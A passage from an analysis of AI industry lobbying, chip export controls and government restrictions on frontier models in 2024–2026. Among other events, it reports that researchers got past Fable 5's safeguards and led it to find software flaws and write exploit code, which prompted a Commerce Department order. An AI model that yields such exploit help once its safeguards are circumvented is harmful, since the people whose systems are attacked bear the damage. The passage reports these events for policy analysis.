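| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Asked for weaker enforcement before any harm, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it |
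| Ten-year federal ban on state AI rules, 2025 | Lobbied against it | Large technology companies lobbied for it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Supported it | Two trade groups opposed it, and three more did so unless the legislature amended it |
| Federal rules, 2026 | Circulated the October draft, then published the five principles | OpenAI proposed a national framework based on state laws |

The row on SB 53 comes from an analysis by the California State Assembly. Opponents of the bill as it stood included TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, whose members or funders include some of the largest technology companies. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the analysis named as a supporter.

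Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that Anthropic's lobbying against the federal ban angered White House staff working on AI. A company that wanted only friendly federal rules would have had reason to stay quiet. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

Lobbying records suggest the same, although they are hard to interpret because the totals cover every subject. In 2024 Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million, but Meta also lobbies about privacy, children's safety and competition law.

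Election spending is more specific to AI. Meta put $65 million into its political campaign on AI before the 2026 midterm elections and later withdrew $25 million, leaving $40 million, according to a journalist's report that thezvi quotes. Another group opposed to strict state regulation raised more than $100 million, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Most of the industry's money has therefore gone towards preventing strict rules, which weakens the charge that the industry is seeking protection through regulation.

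OpenAI's lobbying record fits better with the opposite charge, that incumbents resist safety rules. In 2023, TIME obtained documents showing that OpenAI had asked European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk by default, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", under which Congress would base national rules on recent and pending state laws. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the proposal came out the same week Altman met congressional leaders. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had warned California against AI regulation. It may have changed its mind as the risks became clearer, or it may have preferred familiar state rules to whatever Congress might otherwise write.

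Research on capture in AI policy also gives more support to the worry about weak rules. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or too much emphasis on some goals over others. The method they described most often was agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers discuss. Because the study collected expert opinions from a small group, it can't show how often capture has happened.

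Sacks's accusation fits Anthropic better than its competitors, because Anthropic asked for rules that it already followed. But SB 53's most burdensome duties don't apply to the startups he wanted to protect, and the leaked draft would have reduced the government's power over Anthropic and everyone else. The evidence that Anthropic tried to burden small competitors is weak. There is better evidence that in October it was prepared to accept the loss of state authority in exchange for a federal law that would rarely have stopped a model.

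The public learned about that trade only because someone leaked the draft. Lobbying records show how much a company spent and which bills it discussed, but usually not the wording it asked for. Developers that want credit for supporting regulation could publish every bill and amendment they send to legislators the same day. Outsiders could then check whether a company that praises a bill in public is asking for a weaker version in private.

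## Use of the frameworks in national industrial policy

A rule that keeps a powerful model, or the chips needed to train one, away from a foreign rival may prevent an attack, and may also leave domestic companies with fewer competitors. Sometimes a government openly wants to favour its own firms, but more often it imposes restrictions for security reasons and changes the market as a side effect. Companies also invoke foreign rivals when they lobby for policies that would also help them commercially.

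One American bill, the Gain AI Act of 2025, did state a preference for domestic firms. It would have given US companies first claim on advanced AI chips before sellers could ship them to China. Microsoft and Amazon, both large buyers of these chips, supported it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to strip the bill from that year's defence legislation. Some of America's largest companies were on each side, so the bill would have favoured some domestic firms over others.

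### Chip controls as a way to buy time

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In November 2026 Amodei asked for much tighter limits. According to Infocom, he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stop people there from remotely using data centres abroad. He also wants stronger protection for model weights and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model.

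His justification is that a longer American lead would give companies room to be careful. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and both countries progress at the same speed. Six months of safety work would then use up the whole lead. Now suppose a shortage of chips slows Chinese developers by a quarter. In a year they make only nine months of progress:

0.75 × 12 = 9

American companies could spend three months of that year on safety and still end it six months ahead. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that controls slow China by any particular amount.

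The argument also assumes that the companies would use the time gained from chip controls for safety. If Anthropic led China by six months but OpenAI by only six weeks, competition with OpenAI could keep it from using any of that time for safety. Amodei's proposal to let the government block training when safeguards lag would address this. But by early December Congress was close to passing the chip controls, while his safety rules were still only an outline.

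Congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence legislation. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports, the Chip Security Act would target smuggling, and the Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The sponsors quoted in The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) cited Nvidia's dealings with the Singapore company Megaspeed and how China gets advanced chips, but didn't mention any developer's capability thresholds.

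Chip controls support the frameworks' security measures in one way. A state that is short of chips can do less with stolen model weights, because it needs chips to run them. But the shortage also makes theft more attractive, because stealing a trained model saves the chips needed to train one.

AI companies often appeal to national rivalry. Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", using this to argue both against a pause and for export controls. OpenAI described the most capable systems as vital to countries' security and competitiveness. Anthropic and OpenAI would both benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, and most of the immediate cost of chip controls would fall on other companies, such as Nvidia and the Dutch equipment maker ASML.

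Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing for AI incidents. A company that only wanted to exploit fear of China would have little reason to ask for coordination. But coordination is hard to combine with his request to slow China down, because Beijing may not want to join a slowdown with a country that is trying to hold it back regardless.

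The US government has been less consistent about keeping chips from China than its security arguments suggest. RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) describes congressional records showing that the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The approvals don't establish how many chips arrived, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping its H200, the most advanced chip it could sell there. But approvals on this scale are hard to reconcile with a determined effort to deny chips to Chinese developers.

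### The order that switched off Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

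The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, and said all of them could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help with this exploit from a Chinese model.

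The government may have had another reason for the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but its order covered every foreign person worldwide. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis for the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, calls this unprecedented. The order also treated remote use of a model as an export, although Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.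 A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Protectionism seems a poor explanation for the restriction, which covered allies as well as adversaries but also cut off the American customers of an American company. Ballesteros, in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, cites reporting that officials chose the nationality rule because it was a fast, legally available way to force a broader pause.

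American organisations got an advantage when access returned. On 26 June Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored the model to a group of US organisations. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, when Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access to other domestic and foreign partners. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, so the head start was short. But for those few days, a foreign hospital's access to the best defensive tool depended on the US government as well as on Anthropic.

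When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). This is an industrial aim, but one phrase in a social media post is weak evidence of why he imposed the order. OpenAI faced a similar restriction that month. At the government's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers.

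Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both companies asked for a fixed review process to replace these case-by-case decisions. Published criteria would also make favouritism easier to detect, because equally secure German and American banks should get the same decision.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all of which already had safety frameworks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

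- Controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent board committee that receives the findings and sees that the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers includes a capability threshold or a condition for withholding a model. The accord creates no legal duties, common auditor or common testing method. Amodei welcomed it, but argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

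The administration has been open about its industrial aims. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Trump called the accord self-policing, and *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration therefore helped American developers by making few demands of them.

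The accord's six signatories, all American companies, also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This could eventually give them an advantage if governments required their AI suppliers to meet those standards, because competitors would have to follow rules the six had written. No government seems to have required this yet.

### China's frameworks

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, set up safety teams and be more open about their work, but set no capability thresholds for stopping a release.

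In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a more detailed framework. It resembles the American frameworks and sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for risks that developers should not accept. The dangers it covers include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and AI that copies itself or deceives its developers. The laboratory tested a range of recent models and found none that had crossed a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risk.

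The laboratory's framework doesn't bind commercial developers such as Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 would help with cyberattacks despite its safeguards. People in China can write and apply a framework much like OpenAI's, but there is no public sign that one has delayed a major Chinese release.

The Chinese state's framework combines safety with industrial policy more openly. The first version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2024, lists supply chain disruption among the risks of AI. It attributes this disruption to countries that use export restrictions and other "unilateral coercive measures" to hold back development. Under this framework, a Chinese official can treat an American chip ban as a safety problem. In July 2026, Beijing similarly called the three chip bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply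 chains*).

China has also used security as a reason to avoid American products. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American proposals to put tracking technology in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. The worry about tracking may have been sincere, but the advice also helped Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor.

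### European rules and European dependence

American officials have often treated Europe's AI rules as a burden on American companies. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned foreign governments against putting more pressure on US technology companies. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital regulations, in his view, discriminated against American technology.

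The EU's duties for the most powerful models fall mainly on American developers, because they make most of those models. But the duties would apply equally to France's Mistral if it trained a model of the same size, and European industrial interests have generally pushed for weaker rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for general-purpose models, partly to protect Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act, which suggests they didn't see those parts as protection from foreign competition.

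After the June order, a European Commission spokesman warned that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) reports.

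Twenty-five days after the order, the European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, the Commission objects that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use the best models. It accepts that safety may justify restricted access, but wants clear criteria for admitting European organisations. It planned to publish a guide to such access by the end of 2026, including measures to take if a company or foreign government withdraws a model. The guide would impose no new duties on developers.

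The plan also has industrial aims. The Commission wants large investments in European frontier AI and more outside evaluators in Europe, because most leading evaluators are based elsewhere. More evaluators would improve safety wherever they were located, and Europe has a good reason to want some that don't depend on American companies for business. But if regulators favoured European evaluators over equally good American ones, the policy would also protect European industry from competition.

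European researchers disagree about how to respond. Gitta Kutyniok, of LMU Munich, called for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that European governments built up to compete with American companies. Paul Röttger, of the Oxford Internet Institute, doubted that Europe could match models like Mythos, and preferred to secure access through contracts and credible threats in trade policy. Contracts would be cheaper and faster, but Anthropic would have had to obey the June order whatever it had promised its European customers.

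### From a threshold to market share

In principle, a safety framework could affect national market shares. A model would cross a threshold, the framework would call for protection against foreign states, a government would then limit exports, and customers would switch suppliers.

| Step | What happened | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold calls for security against states | Google recommends RAND's level 4 for a model that can fully automate AI research | Clear from the framework |
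| Security concerns lead to chip limits | Amodei asked Congress for tighter controls; leaders attached three bills to the defence legislation | Weak: the bills were already advancing |
| Security concerns lead to limits on foreign users | Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Good for security, none for a threshold |
| Chip limits shift market share | Huawei shipped more chips in China, and Nvidia stopped selling the H200 there | Moderate, with other causes |
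| Limits on foreign users shift market share | The EU planned for withdrawn access | Little so far |

The timing of the chip bills is the best test of the second step. The Senate moved to include all three bills in July 2026, four months before Anthropic announced that it had met its automated-research threshold and Amodei called for the bills to pass. In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include them. Anthropic may have helped the bills through the final negotiations, but its threshold can't have caused the campaign for them.

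A threshold that calls for stronger security does not by itself justify limits on foreign users. Security levels protect a model's weights from theft, and ordinary customers who query the model never receive the weights. A developer could therefore meet Google's recommended security level while serving customers in every country. To justify excluding foreigners, a government has to cite other dangers, such as cyberattacks or distillation. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for either, and Commerce acted on a report about a jailbreak.

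There is more evidence that chip controls affect market share, but they seem to help Chinese chipmakers at the expense of American ones. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an article by a former congressman who opposes the bills, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier:

572,000 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 1.9

Huawei's shipments therefore nearly doubled, though its share would have stayed the same if the whole market had grown as fast. The article says American chipmakers were losing significant market share at the time. It attributes this to American controls, but Beijing's advice against buying Nvidia's chips probably contributed too.

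The former congressman compares the chip bills with his 1998 vote to subject American communications satellites to the same export rules as missiles. Officials feared that satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, which needed no American permission. The policy hurt American industry even though the security concern was real. That doesn't by itself show that the chip bills are a mistake, because a government may reasonably accept lost sales to prevent a more serious danger.

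The Match Act would have mixed commercial effects on makers of chipmaking equipment. It could cost ASML a great deal, since the company expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. American equipment makers already face strict limits on sales to China, so the law would reduce an advantage their foreign competitors now have. That would benefit American industry even if all the bill's supporters cared only about security.

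Losing access to American models seems to have changed European buying much less. According to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, researchers found that most European businesses still put performance and productivity ahead of digital independence. Many would struggle to find an equally good European model. A longer or second shutdown might change these priorities, and open-weight Chinese models would be an obvious substitute because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy.

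This would also work against Washington's export policy. The Trump administration's American AI Exports Program promotes complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. A government trying to persuade foreign customers to depend on American AI has a strong commercial reason not to switch it off. The June order is therefore better evidence of concern about security than of a plan to help American companies.

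The Trump administration's general hostility to safety rules also weighs against the idea that it uses frameworks as an industrial-policy tool. The officials who most want American companies to win mostly see safety requirements as an obstacle. Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter regulation. Amodei also appeals to rivalry with China, but he does so to argue for export controls that would let companies be more careful.

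Developers have also paid for some of their own restrictions. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annual revenue was then running at about $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million would have been:

0.2 ÷ 5 = 4%

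The ban lost Anthropic revenue, a real sacrifice for a company competing for every large customer. But the ban also made it harder for Chinese developers to use Claude's answers to build cheaper competitors, so Anthropic may have given up some of that revenue to protect its lead.
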